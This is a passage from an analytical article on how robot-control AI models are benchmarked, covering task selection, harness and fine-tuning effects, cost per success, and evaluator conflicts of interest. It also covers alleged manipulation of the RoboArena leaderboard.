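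Hy-Embodied ranks first only because of the memory tasks. Without them, Spatial Forcing would lead by 9.0% to 8.0%. The team gives each category equal weight, so the six memory tasks count for as much as the 12 generalisation tasks. Giving each task equal weight instead would shrink Hy-Embodied's lead from 0.8 points to about 0.25. Either weighting is defensible, but neither suits a buyer whose robot doesn't need memory.

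The ranking of models can change even within a category. For generalisation, the team ran half the trials in familiar scenes and half with new backgrounds, lighting, objects and up to 25 distracting items. Hy-Embodied had the highest progress score in familiar scenes, 21.98 out of 100, but scored 1.57 in the altered ones, where six other models did better. Spatial Forcing scored highest in the altered scenes, with 6.98, down from 21.25 in the familiar ones. So someone who tests models on many tasks but in only one tidy setting could still choose the wrong one for a home where the surroundings vary.

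### Easy tasks and hard ones

*RoboDojo* also has 18 real-world tasks, six for each of three two-armed robots. Ten of the models attempted each task ten times and succeeded in 67 of the 1,800 trials, whereas human operators succeeded every time.

Stacking bowls accounts for 33 of the 67 successes, and the six easiest tasks together account for 60. The models succeeded in 7 of 1,200 trials on the other 12 tasks. A test of only the six easiest tasks would have produced an average success rate of 10%, about 17 times the rate on the other 12.

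Easy tasks can also fail to show which model is better. On the two easiest, stacking bowls and standing up bottles, π0.5 and InternVLA-A1 each succeeded in 11 of 20 trials. On the other 16 tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 12 of 160 trials and InternVLA-A1 in two. Across all 18, π0.5 leads by 5.6 points, with a margin of error of about 3.9 points if the tasks are treated as a random sample. The margin of error is smaller than in the worked example because both models failed most trials on the hard tasks, so their success rates there differed little.

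*RoboDojo* repeated the whole real test three times with three of the models, and their overall success rates had a standard deviation of 1.3 points or less. π0.5 varied by 1.0 point overall, even though its results on one task, storing something in a safe, varied by 23. This suggests that the robots and the scoring are consistent. But every repeat used the same 18 tasks, so the results don't show how much the choice of tasks matters. If those tasks were a random sample, that choice alone could easily have moved π0.5's overall rate by four points.

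A model can score high on a few tasks and still fail at nearly everything harder. Robocurve's 97% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which is probably a progress score and not a success rate, covers only six of *RoboDojo*'s 18 real tasks. Results on harder tasks suggest that the model would do far worse on some of the other 12. On the hardest tasks for RoboDojo-RC's real robots, the top language model succeeds one time in ten, and Playground estimates that each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 in model use.

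Tasks also may not have a fixed order of difficulty. Capping a pen was one of Robocurve's six tasks, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 60% of the time. Its score for the task was probably well above that because of partial credit. In the *RoboDojo* results from July, ten models made 100 attempts in total to cap a pen, and all of them failed. Robocurve's set-up may have made the task easier, but different tasks may also be hard for a language model. An evaluator who picks "medium" tasks by testing VLAs could end up with a test that is too easy or impossible for coding agents.

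Tests are also running out of hard tasks faster than before. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Mastered tasks still count towards the average but do little to separate the leading models. A 16-task test on which every leading model masters seven tasks and fails five has only four left to compare them.

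Evaluators can choose tasks that models complete about half the time, as the Toyota team tried to do. This makes differences between models easier to detect, but it also makes the test less representative. If two models are equally good at most jobs and differ on a few, a test built from those few will show a larger gap than an ordinary user would notice.

### When every model scores zero

Robots' Last Exam has the opposite problem to saturation, a *floor effect*, because it is so hard that every model tested failed. It puts language models in simulated workplaces, where they must make milk tea, prepare coffee or scan shopping at a till. Each model is told what to deliver but not the steps. The project launched with ten scenes on show, and its first round used 16 complete jobs in eight scenes. Nine models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, attempted each job once while controlling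 a simulated Astribot S1, a mobile robot with two arms, and all nine scored zero.

When every model scores zero, the result can't rank them, and it doesn't show that they are equally bad. A model that could finish one job in ten would still fail all 16 in nearly one exam out of five, yet it would be much more useful than a model that could finish one in a thousand. The 144 attempts without a success do establish that these models can hardly ever do such work through a robot body.

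Two models that differ a great deal in skill can both score zero on long tasks. If a job has five steps and every step must succeed, a model that completes each step 80% of the time finishes the job 33% of the time. A model that completes each step 50% of the time finishes the job 3% of the time, and at 20% a step, a model finishes about three times in 10,000. In a test of 16 such jobs, the last two models would usually both score zero.

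A task may also be broken. The team had a reference program complete every task before adding it to the exam, which rules out many faults. But that program could read the simulator's internal state, and 新浪科技 doesn't say whether it had to use the Astribot's arms. Having people complete the tasks with the same robot and cameras, as *RoboDojo* did, would be more convincing.

The team also ran an easier version without the robot's body, in which models directly controlled two floating grippers and a movable camera. Fable 5.2 finished five of the 16 jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. Fable's lead is weak evidence that it is the better model. Even against a model that finished none, such as the original GPT-6 Astra, Fable has five wins, no losses and 11 draws. If two models were equally good, one of them would win all five decided jobs once in 16 times. Running each job only once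 is a good way to cover many jobs on a fixed budget, but 16 jobs are too few to rank the models reliably.

Fable's successes also took a lot of time and computation. It spent about five hours on each job, on average, and read some 54 million tokens (the chunks of text or image that a language model processes). Programming and handling files made up 38% of its tool requests and none of GPT-6.2 Astra's. A one-hour limit might have changed the ranking considerably.

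The models' scores differ more when the jobs are split into 80 separate subtasks. Opus 5.5 completed 48.75% of these, and GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Qwen4-Max each completed over 20%, although none of these three finished a whole job. However, the team prepares a correct starting state for each subtask. In a whole job, the model has to work with the results of its previous step, such as loosely packed coffee or a crooked cup. The subtasks therefore test single skills more than they test whether a model can cope with its own small mistakes.

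Tasks that no model can yet do are still useful for detecting new abilities. XDOF's T-shirt task did not distinguish between models for months, until GPT-6.2 Astra first succeeded at it. A test can reasonably include a few such tasks, as long as it has others for ranking the models.

### Whether a few tasks can predict the rest

A few well-chosen tasks might still predict how models do on the rest, much as a short exam can predict the results of a longer one, if most tasks depend on the same skills. A model that sees well, aims accurately and recovers from mistakes should then do better at most jobs. In the formula, σ would be small, because the better model would lead by a similar amount on nearly every task.

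There is good evidence that a few tasks can, to some extent, stand for many. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Across all 30 models in *RoboDojo*, the rank correlation between precision and memory scores is 0.89, even though the two categories seem to require quite different skills. A single real task also predicts the ranking on other tasks better than one might expect. Ranking the ten models by how often they stacked the bowls gives a correlation of about 0.64 with their ranking on the other 17 tasks.

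NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard fits the same pattern. The five lowest-ranked models keep the same order across three groups of simulated runs, except for one reversal between π0 and paligemma-binning, which are close together throughout. NVIDIA also writes that the RoboLab ranking correlates strongly with RoboArena's, which comes from real robots in many laboratories. Both tests consist largely of pick-and-place tasks, so this is better evidence that results on some pick-and-place tasks predict results on others than that they predict, say, how well a model folds shirts.

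Correlations across a whole field come mostly from the gap between good models and bad ones. Among the eight models that *RoboDojo* names as its leading group, the correlation between precision and memory is only 0.17, and the correlations for the other pairs of categories range from 0.29 to 0.79. Some of the drop would occur in any group selected for a high average, since a model that is weak in one category has to be strong in another to get in. Eight models also give only a rough estimate. But people mostly consult rankings to choose between leading models, and a short test seems to predict least about those models.

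In RoboColiseum's October results, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had nearly identical totals. 新智元 reports that Opus was the best of the four language models at spatial understanding and general manipulation, while Astra was the best at following instructions and coping with disturbances. A short test would have put either Opus or Astra clearly ahead, depending on which pair of categories it covered.

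Correlations can also break down as developers change how they train models. Coding tests could be a cheap substitute for robot trials if the correlation Playground found between language models' coding results and their robot ratings held for new models. But GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating is 382 points higher than its coding results predict, based on models released before October. On Playground's scale, that means the prediction understates its odds of outscoring a given rival by a factor of nine. Playground suspects that laboratories have begun fine-tuning language models specifically for robots, in which case the correlation failed for the models that people most wanted to know about.

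Robot skills have also improved at different rates. In Playground's index, the best model's relative performance rose 2.4-fold overall between August 2025 and August 2026 but did not measurably improve on precision tasks. Over the next three months, the leading model's odds rose 21-fold on precision tasks, compared with a little over ninefold overall. Precision tasks alone would therefore have understated the field's progress in the first period and overstated it in the second.

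A short test can probably sort models into strong, middling and weak, and that is enough to decide which ones deserve a longer test. Using it to choose between the top models requires more evidence. An evaluator would have to pick the tasks using one set of models, then check how well scores on those tasks predict the full test scores of newer models that weren't used to pick them.

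## Whether a comparison measures the model or the rest of the system

Even a long test on well-chosen tasks shows only which *system* did better. Leaderboards usually attribute the result to the model, but the harness, fine-tuning, robot, cameras and time allowed can all change a score while the model stays the same.

An evaluator can keep most of these things the same when comparing two VLAs or two language models, but nearly all of them differ between a coding agent and a VLA.

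| | Typical VLA | Typical coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Written instructions, sometimes practice trials |
| Information during a trial | Images, joint positions and a short instruction | The same, plus notes, past moves and often a longer task description |
| Output | Movements | Code or target positions, which other software turns into movements |
| Time per decision | Usually well under a second | Often 10 seconds or more |
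| Cost of running it | Mostly the computer it runs on | Fees for every trial |

A coding agent may beat a vision-language-action (VLA) model because it understands the task better, because the VLA had too few demonstrations, or because the evaluator was willing to wait for the agent to finish.

### One model in different harnesses

The clearest example is the pair of tests that Toropov reported for Toloka in October, each with 20 fixed scenes. In the easier test, the robot had to put a single object into a single container. In the harder one, it had to pick a named object out of three and put it in the correct one of two containers. Toloka kept the robot's low-level controller the same and changed only the software that turned camera images into movement commands. Toloka used GPT-6 Astra in three ways.

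| What Astra did | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a conventional control program in advance | 60% (12 of 20) | 30% (6 of 20) |
| Chose movements directly from the images | – | 90% (18 of 20) |
| Chose from preset movements described in text | 25% (5 of 20) | – |

The 95% confidence intervals are 70% to 97% for acting from images and 11% to 47% for choosing preset movements. They don't overlap, even though the preset movements had the easier test. Toloka sells datasets and promotes its own model ranking, so its report is partly advertising. The 90% therefore calls for caution, but advertising hardly explains such a large gap between two uses of the same model. An evaluator who had tried only the preset movements would have concluded that Astra was bad at controlling robots.

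However, a good harness doesn't make every model perform well. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, used one harness to run three language models on all 42 of *RoboDojo*'s simulated tasks. GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 22.5%, compared with 0.9% for the older GPT-5.5 and 1.9% for DeepSeek-Flash. GPT-5.5 might have done better in a harness designed around it, but the model probably accounts for most of the 25-fold gap. *VIA* (2026), named after its harness, found a similar pattern using OpenAI's coding tool Codex, with success rates of 38% for Terra 5.6, 73% for Sol 5.6 and 100% for GPT-6 Astra.

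The same kind of help can improve one system and harm another. In *VIA*, a written list of example positions for the gripper raised success on simulated tasks from 62% to 76% with Anthropic's Claude Code, and from 68% to 74% with Codex. When Zhang and colleagues gave Astra a written example of each task, its success rate fell from 22.9% to 12.9% over 340 matched trials. They suggest that Astra may have copied positions from the example, where the objects were in different places.

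Earlier language models could do little to control robots without help. Anthropic found that its models completed at most 5.5% of tasks with low-level control, but far more when they supervised a vision-language-action (VLA) model. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes a study of models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, in which extra software for debugging and reusing code made up for the lack of human-designed building blocks.

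### GPT-6 Astra with and without π0.5

The robotics company Galbot tested Astra alone and with a VLA. In the simulated manipulation tests in its paper *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the VLA, π0.5, proposed a sequence of small movements. Astra then either let the robot carry out the first few or replaced them with a short correction of its own.

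| Simulated test | Trials per system | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Astra with π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten two-armed tasks from RoboDojo | 50 | 16% | 26% | 48% |
| Ten mostly pick-and-place tasks from RoboLab | 50 | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| 15 household tasks from RoboCasa | 75 | 23% | 33% | 39% |
| Ten tasks with multi-fingered hands (progress score) | 50 | 44 | 17 | 62 |

The 16% comes from published results, which Galbot reweighted to match its choice of tasks and scenes. The other figures are Galbot's own.

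Adding π0.5 helped Astra considerably on the RoboDojo tasks but not on the RoboLab ones. On RoboLab, Astra alone succeeded in only three more trials than the combination, which could be luck. Galbot had a version of π0.5 fine-tuned for the RoboDojo tasks, but RoboLab supplies no training data for its tasks. Galbot suggests that proposals from a VLA that is poorly adapted to a task may do more harm than good. The RoboLab tasks were also so easy for Astra that adding π0.5 could hardly have improved its results.

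Whether Astra or π0.5 did better also varied from test to test. Astra did much better on RoboLab, but π0.5, after fine-tuning on 100 demonstrations per task, did much better with multi-fingered hands. On RoboCasa, π0.5 succeeded in 13 of 25 trials on simple tasks from its training, compared with 7 for Astra. On multi-step tasks that were new to π0.5, it succeeded in 1 of 25 trials, compared with 14 for Astra.

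It is hard to attribute the combined result on RoboDojo to one model. Astra made the decisions, but 85.6% of the movements the robot carried out came from π0.5. Galbot writes that performance "depends on the complete system". In a separate walking test with scripted commands, raising the robot's gait frequency improved its average score from 706 to 747 without any change to a model.

Different harnesses may also explain why two teams got different results with Astra on one of RoboDojo's tasks, imitating a sorting sequence. Zhang and colleagues measured a 36% success rate over 50 trials, while Galbot's version without π0.5 failed all five of its trials. Five trials are too few to be sure the systems differ, since one with a 36% success rate would fail five times in a row about one time in nine. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) lists five projects that used GPT-6 Astra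 to control robots. Their setups ranged from direct control to a fixed set of actions guided by demonstrations, so a success rate for Astra means little unless the harness is named.

### Fine-tuning can change the winner

Zhang and colleagues report that Astra scored 22.5% on RoboDojo, higher than all 40 robot models on the public leaderboard. The best of those, DM0.5, scored 19.3%. Astra's lead depends on the "open" tasks, the only category without demonstrations, where it averaged 31.0% and DM0.5 averaged 2.1%. Across the other four categories, DM0.5 leads by 23.7% to 20.4%. Astra received no demonstrations for any task, but unlike the robot models, it received a written description of each task and its scoring stages.

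An evaluator could probably put either a VLA or an untuned general model first by choosing how many demonstrations to fine-tune the VLA on. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) compared Qwen-3.8-27B, which had no demonstrations, with several VLAs fine-tuned on 10, 30 or 50 demonstrations per task. The VLAs matched Qwen's success rate at around 30. But even with 50, they did clearly worse when the objects or their positions changed, while Qwen mostly kept its success rate.

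Fine-tuning can also change how VLAs rank against each other. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five VLAs with and without task-specific training. On a Franka arm, π0.5 ranked last without this training and first with it, while G0.5 fell from second place to last. Only three of the ten pairs of models stayed in the same order. The two tests used different tasks, starting versions of the models and measures, so fine-tuning may not explain all of the change in ranking.

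The untuned test also included language models, which made more progress than a VLA in 394 of 901 paired comparisons and less in 265. The fine-tuned test left them out, so the results can't show whether Astra would beat a fine-tuned π0.5, which someone with a specific job in mind would want to know.

### RoboChallenge and its Table30 benchmark

RoboChallenge lets outsiders control its robots over the internet. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's first benchmark, Table30, which has 30 tasks on or around a table, including stacking bowls, plugging in network cables and making a vegetarian sandwich. The project started with ten robots of four types: UR5, Franka and ARX-5 single arms, and the two-armed Cobot Magic ALOHA. Entrants can fine-tune their models on up to 1,000 demonstrations per task.

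The model runs on the entrant's own computer. It requests camera images, receives them with exact timestamps, and sends back movements, which wait in a queue until the robot carries them out. Entrants write their own harnesses and can decide, for example, whether the robot keeps moving while the model computes its next action. Yakefu and colleagues chose this approach partly because they had found it "extremely tricky" to get other people's models running correctly, but it leaves the hosts unable to check which model is running.

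Each model gets 10 trials per task, or 300 in total. A trial earns up to 10 points for progress, minus half a point for each retry.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Who did it | Success rate | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Separately for each task | RoboChallenge team | 43% | 62 |
| π0 | Separately for each task | RoboChallenge team | 28% | 46 |
| π0.5 | Together for all tasks on one type of robot | Student volunteers | 18% | 31 |
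| CogACT | Separately for each task | Student volunteers | 12% | 22 |
| π0 | Together for all tasks on one type of robot | Student volunteers | 9% | 20 |

The two versions of π0.5 are 25 points apart, which is more than the gap between π0.5 and π0 when the same team fine-tuned both. The separately trained version used all the demonstrations for each task, while the jointly trained version used only about 50 per task. Different people also trained the two versions, so the results can't show how much of the gap came from the data, the joint training or the volunteers' inexperience. π0's 17-point lead over CogACT is uncertain for the same reason, because the organisers trained π0 and the volunteers trained CogACT. PhAIL also fine-tuned other developers' models, though it followed published recipes.

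These details are easily lost when others repeat the scores. *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge*, a page on the benchmark-collecting site Wizwand, lists a later model, DM0, at 37.3% and π0.5 at 17.67%. The π0.5 figure is for the jointly trained version, and the separately trained version had scored higher than DM0. A reader who didn't know this would think that DM0 was twice as good as π0.5.

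### The person who sets up the scene

According to Yakefu and colleagues, the success rate of the same model on the same task with the same objects can change from 0% to 100% between tests. They traced part of the problem to the people running the trials. On two tasks, they compared three kinds of tester:

- *Experienced testers* had collected the training demonstrations and tried to arrange the objects in the same way.
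- *Newcomers* had only read the instructions.
- *Adaptive testers* had built the models and tried to get the best results they could.

The adaptive testers got higher success rates because they noticed where the robot tended to succeed and kept putting the object near those spots, in a way that looked random. The newcomers' results were the least stable because they didn't know how far to move the object and could hit good or bad spots by accident. Two tasks are too few to estimate the usual size of this effect, but they show how a tester could bias results without changing the model or miscounting trials.

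RoboChallenge addresses this with the same photo overlay that helps with paired trials. The tester moves the objects until the live image matches a photograph from a demonstration. Yakefu and colleagues report that this gave more stable results than even the experienced testers did. Entrants could in theory train their models to suit those scenes, but the team had not seen this happen.

Even when the scenes match, the light may change or a camera may slip between one model's test and another's. Yakefu and colleagues therefore describe a second procedure for direct comparisons, in which the tester prepares a scene and the software then picks a model at random without revealing which one. They had not yet used it, but PhAIL's tests work in much the same way.

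### Robots and cameras

A model that leads on one robot may do badly on another. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the same five VLAs for several robots, with five tasks per robot and 25 trials per task. The table gives the success rates on three of the robots.

| Model | SO-101 | Franka | Two YAM arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 82% | 42% | 20% |
| π0.5 | 78% | 84% | 94% |
| MolmoAct 2 | 59% | 54% | 50% |
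| G0.5 | 40% | 16% | 75% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 | 37% | 41% | 30% |

GR00T ranked first on SO-101 arms but last on YAM arms, so a laboratory with only one of these robots would have reached a different conclusion depending on which it had. On another robot, the Unitree G1 humanoid, no model completed any task. Nguyen and colleagues measured the agreement between rankings across all four robots as 0.24, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The tasks also differed from robot to robot, so the robots themselves may explain only part of the disagreement.

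Camera views also affect results, though the evidence is weaker. Zhang and colleagues took eight scenes in which Astra had picked up an object and repeated them with fewer camera views. Astra succeeded in six without the head camera, and in three with only the right wrist camera. Some of that drop might be chance, because they had picked scenes in which Astra had already succeeded. PhAIL found that GR00T did 22 points worse when a tote blocked the camera's view. Yakefu and colleagues argue instead that VLAs cope well with changes in the background, but their evidence is weaker than PhAIL's. It is mainly that a model's output stayed much the same when they altered images from one typical run.

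### Time and cost per completed task

A success rate leaves out how long each success took and how much it cost. If the robot can try again after a failure, dividing the cost per trial by the success rate gives the average cost of a completed task, as with Robocurve's blocks.

Playground estimated that each success on the hardest real-robot tasks cost $115 and took 30 minutes, with one success in ten trials. That is about $11.50 and three minutes per trial. If the model succeeded nine times in ten at the same cost per trial, each success would cost about $13.

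Cost per success can reverse a ranking. In Toloka's harder test, Astra succeeded in 90% of trials at about $5 each when it acted from the images, or $5.56 per success. The control program that Astra had written in advance succeeded in 30%. It would still be cheaper per success if it cost less than $1.67 per trial, which seems likely for a program that doesn't need to consult Astra during the trial. This only helps if failures are harmless, since a robot can't try again after breaking a glass.

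Counting completed tasks per hour can also reverse a ranking. Astra's 19 successes in Robocurve's block test, at 2.5 minutes per trial, amount to about 23 blocks an hour. In PhAIL, π0.5 moved 64 items an hour despite completing less than half of its work. These figures show how a fast, unreliable model could get more done than a slow, reliable one, although someone would have to deal with the failures. The robots and objects were different, so π0.5 isn't necessarily faster at the same job.

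Time limits can determine the result before a trial begins. PhAIL allowed 30 seconds per item, so a system that needs 2.5 minutes would have failed almost every time. Zhang and colleagues limited Astra to 100 decisions per trial. In one of the trials with a single wrist camera, Astra failed within that limit but succeeded on a rerun with a limit of 170 decisions and more time to move. One rerun is weak evidence, but it suggests that some failures show only that the model reached a limit.

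Simulations can hide delays by pausing while the model works. In Galbot's walking test, Astra needed 250 decisions to control 30 seconds of movement and took an average of 40 seconds over each, so the simulation spent nearly three hours waiting. A planner built for the task took about 0.08 seconds per decision. Pausing makes little difference when a cup is standing on a table, but a real robot that had to wait for a decision in mid-stride would fall over.

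Measuring the resources a system uses can also strengthen a result. Across Galbot's 50 RoboDojo trials, Astra used 1.13 billion tokens alone and 625 million with π0.5. That is about 87 million tokens per success for Astra alone and 26 million for the combination. Most of these tokens were repeated input, which usually costs less than new input, so the difference in price may be smaller. Rivière and Denain considered speed and cost alongside reliability when they graded robots, and Artificial Analysis reports speed and cost for its humanoid test. Many leaderboards, however, rank models only by success or progress.

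### The same conditions or the best setup

Evaluators disagree about how to deal with these differences. Some want every model to have the same harness and data, so that any gap in performance must come from the model. RoboColiseum, for example, ran four language models with one harness. RoboDojo standardises the hardware, layout, lighting, resets and software interface of its real-robot tests.

Equal conditions may suit one model better than another. If Toloka had given every language model the same menu of preset movements, the comparison would not have shown most of what Astra can do.

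Others want to see each developer's best setup. RoboChallenge is closer to this approach, since entrants build their own harnesses and can train however they like for a single task. Yakefu and colleagues argue that a fixed interface would exclude methods that need close control over timing. Buyers also usually care more about what a system can do than about which part is responsible. But results from a best-setup contest depend on the effort put into each entry as well as the quality of the model, and a model whose developer doesn't enter may have only volunteers to prepare it.

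In their fine-tuned test, Nguyen and colleagues compromised by giving every VLA the same 100 demonstrations per task but using each developer's own training recipe.

| Design | Question it answers | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Same harness and data | Which model does best under these conditions? | How well each could do in a setup that suits it |
| Same data, own training recipe | Which model and recipe make the best use of this data? | Whether the model or the recipe made the difference |
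| Each developer's best setup | Which system works best today? | How much of the result came from the model, and how much from preparation |

Of the two extremes, the best-setup design makes more sense for comparing a coding agent with a VLA. A VLA learns a new job mainly from demonstrations, whereas Astra did worse when Zhang and colleagues gave it a demonstration. This design compares the two systems fairly, but a headline that names only the models overstates the result.

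Evaluators who want to attribute a result to the model could run several language models in several harnesses. If one model came first in all of them, the harness would be an unlikely explanation for its lead. But testing three models in three harnesses takes nine sets of trials instead of three, and evaluators can often run only 10 or 20 trials per task.

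## Whether the evaluators are independent and the results hard to manipulate

An evaluator who picks the harness, the tasks and the time limit can favour a model without falsifying a single trial. It therefore matters what the evaluator stands to gain. Calling an evaluator "independent" usually means only that it didn't build the models, but several other things can compromise a ranking:

- Who owns the evaluator? Its owner may also build, or invest in, one of the ranked models.
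- Who pays? A developer who pays for tests can go elsewhere after a bad result.
- Who chooses the models and tasks? Leaving out a strong rival can change the winner.
- Who runs the trials? A tester can keep putting the object where one robot tends to succeed.
- Who may withhold results?

Withholding results is especially hard to spot because every published trial may be genuine. Suppose a developer privately tests 27 versions of a model for 20 trials each and publishes only the best result. If every version's true success rate is 50%, the published rate will average about 72%.

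*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of Chatbot Arena, which compares language models, found that one developer had tested 27 private variants on the site and that developers who could retract scores had an unfair advantage. Arena, which runs the site, defended its integrity and replied that evidence did not support one of the claims made about it.

### Six evaluators

| Ranking | Run by | Its own models with results there | Who runs the trials |
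|---|---|---|---|
| Robocurve's tests | A start-up backed by Y Combinator | None known | Robocurve |
| AA-Robotics and AA-Robotics-Sim | Artificial Analysis | None known | Artificial Analysis |
| PhAIL | Positronic, with partners | None | Operators who don't know which model is running |
| Robot Intelligence Index | Playground | None known | Mostly the teams behind the benchmarks it combines |
| RoboChallenge | Dexmal, with Hugging Face | DM0 | RoboChallenge's testers, with models on entrants' computers |
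| RoboLab | NVIDIA | Cosmos3, GR00T and DreamZero | NVIDIA in June 2026; unstated for later entries |

Robocurve is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that commits itself to a public purpose. Its profile on Y Combinator's site invites developers to have their models evaluated, but gives no prices and no policy on conflicts of interest, so readers can't tell from it whether a developer that Robocurve ranks is also a customer. Robocurve also decides what to publish and when. Before it released the full results, it announced that Claude Fable 5 had sometimes beaten MolmoAct 2. For its November test, it used tasks that the *RoboDojo* team had written, so it couldn't tailor them to a model, but it chose which six of the 18 to run.

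Artificial Analysis designs its own tests and runs the physical ones in its own laboratory, so it controls nearly everything except the models. Playground has less control over individual trials because it mostly combines other people's results, but it decides which benchmarks to include. It also offers to evaluate developers' models.

Positronic has no model in PhAIL, so it has no obvious reason to prefer π0.5 to GR00T. However, its partner Toloka sells training data, and one of PhAIL's findings was that models did best on the objects with the most training data. That may well be true, but it could also help Toloka sell data. It is unclear whether Artificial Analysis, Positronic or Playground takes money from the developers it ranks.

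The conflict of interest is clearer at RoboChallenge. Dexmal, the robotics company that runs it with Hugging Face, also built DM0, one of the models ranked there. RoboChallenge's team also fine-tuned the version of π0.5 that rivals had to beat, and a host with its own model has little incentive to prepare a competitor's well. There is no sign that the team prepared it badly, since its π0.5 did far better than the volunteers' version. An outside company, Spirit AI, led the ranking in January 2026 with a success rate of 50.33%, according to China Daily (2026), which is some evidence against crude favouritism.

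The same is true of RoboLab. NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy ranked first there in June but is now eighth on NVIDIA's leaderboard, behind ten other entries (some share a rank). This suggests that NVIDIA isn't rigging the ranking in its own favor. It could still have an advantage from knowing the tasks before anyone else.

University projects can have conflicts of interest too. Four of the 29 people who wrote the RoboArena paper worked at NVIDIA, which also provided computing support. Karl Pertsch, one of the project's leaders, was first author of the paper that introduced π0-FAST, and a version of π0-FAST was the strongest model in RoboArena's first ranking. RoboArena relied on blind testing to keep such interests from affecting the results.

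### The manipulation of RoboArena

In June 2026, Pertsch wrote in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that the maintainers had seen "some evidence of benchmark manipulation" over the previous few weeks. Members of the robotics community had reported some of this evidence, and the maintainers had taken steps to protect the benchmark.

According to the newsletter *It Can Think!*, some volunteer teams often failed to finish the evaluations that RoboArena's server assigned them. The newsletter doesn't name the teams, and no developer seems to have answered the allegation in public.

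The newsletter also doesn't explain how unfinished evaluations would help a model, but RoboArena's design suggests a way. Evaluators earn a credit for each comparison they run and can spend it on having other people test their own model. This gives laboratories a reason to volunteer, but it means many evaluators have a model in the ranking. If an evaluator recognised their own model and saw it losing, they could abandon the comparison. The server cancels unfinished sessions after a time limit, so the loss might never count.

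Suppose a model is as good as its rivals and has 50 wins and 50 losses. Without entering any false results, its developer could have abandoned 20 of the losing comparisons, leaving 50 wins and 30 losses, a win rate of 62.5%. That would raise its rating by about 89 points on the usual Elo scale.

The trick works only if the evaluator knows which model is which. RoboArena hides the names, but in the 2025 design developers were expected to run their models on their own servers, and evaluators connected to each model through an internet address. A developer might recognise its own address or notice sudden activity on its server.

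Volunteers may also leave evaluations unfinished for innocent reasons, such as running out of time or giving up on a robot that keeps knocking things over. The ranking could still be biased, because the missing comparisons would not be a random sample.

In 2025, about a year before the allegations, Atreya and colleagues wrote that they had not investigated deliberate tampering by evaluators. They also warned that a measure can stop being a good one once people aim for it, though they thought this was less likely in robotics while models still performed poorly.

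RoboArena now labels models that have had few comparisons. Spirit AI's model had few when it was competing for first place. Any new model starts this way, so the label doesn't imply manipulation, and It Can Think! doesn't accuse Spirit AI of it. The labels should stop readers from trusting a rank based on a handful of results. They would not expose a developer who abandoned losing comparisons over several months, because the developer's model would eventually have plenty of results.

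### Safeguards and their weak points

Blind testing prevents a scorer from favouring a model, as long as the scorer can't identify it. That is difficult when a coding agent competes with a VLA, because the agent's long pauses between movements reveal which one it is. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) showed that an attacker could promote a favourite language model on a site like Chatbot Arena, even though the models' names are hidden, unless the site had bot protection and other defences.

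Random assignment prevents evaluators from choosing weak opponents for a model. In RoboArena, however, the server picks the two models before the evaluator arranges the scene and chooses the task, so an evaluator who recognised a model could choose a task that suited it. RoboChallenge's proposed procedure for direct comparisons is safer because the tester prepares the scene before the software picks a model.

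Unseen tasks make it harder to train a model for the test. Artificial Analysis scores models in scenes that differ from their practice scenes, but the ten tasks are public, so a developer could still train for them. Tasks are also hard to keep secret when a model runs on its developer's computers, because the evaluator has to send those computers the instructions and camera images. After the first test, the evaluator has to trust the developer not to use them to prepare for later tests.

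Rules fixed in advance limit what people can do after seeing the results. Stanford's BEHAVIOR challenge, a simulated competition, counts different saved versions of one team's model as a single entry, which makes it harder to enter many versions and have one score well by luck. A full evaluation should also produce 500 result files, so anyone can see if some are missing. Fixed rules help less if the evaluator wrote them knowing which models would benefit.

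Published records let outsiders check the scoring. BEHAVIOR's rules require a video of each trial and the exact robot configuration, according to Stanford. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) describes a public dataset of individual trial records. RoboArena has released its evaluation data more than once, and Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026) lists a July release with 3,883 evaluation sessions and 10,783 trials.

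Outsiders can check from a video whether the robot capped the pen, but they can't tell from the uploaded videos whether any trials are missing. To detect abandoned comparisons, they would need a list of every trial the software assigned, including those without a result. Such a list would make RoboColosseum's promise to publish failures much more useful.

### Closed tests and open ones

In June, RoboLab's in-house testing was hard to manipulate but covered few models. RoboArena covered many more, but it had too few evaluators to test them all thoroughly and too little control over what those evaluators did.

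RoboLab has since grown to 21 entries, most of them from outside NVIDIA. NVIDIA has paused submissions while it revises the process, but gives no reason on the leaderboard. The leaderboard also doesn't show who ran each entry, which matters more since it began accepting submissions.

In the simulated phase of the HomeRobot challenge, entrants submitted their code and the organisers ran it, so outsiders could take part without controlling the test. *It Can Think!* notes that most current leaderboards don't allow code submission, and that allowing it greatly affects the cost of hosting. Code submission also requires developers to hand over a working copy of their model, which a company that sells access to a language model is unlikely to do.

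Armnet lets anyone submit a compatible model to run on a real robot. Each model gets 20 attempts at pushing a green button with an SO-101 arm. Sensors in the button panel, rather than people, record success, and other users can watch live. The leaderboard shows the lower end of each model's confidence interval, so a short lucky run counts for less. By the Wilson formula, 18 successes in 20 trials give a lower limit of 70%, while 180 in 200 give 85%. Automated testing works well for a button that springs back by itself, but it would be much harder for a task like folding a shirt.

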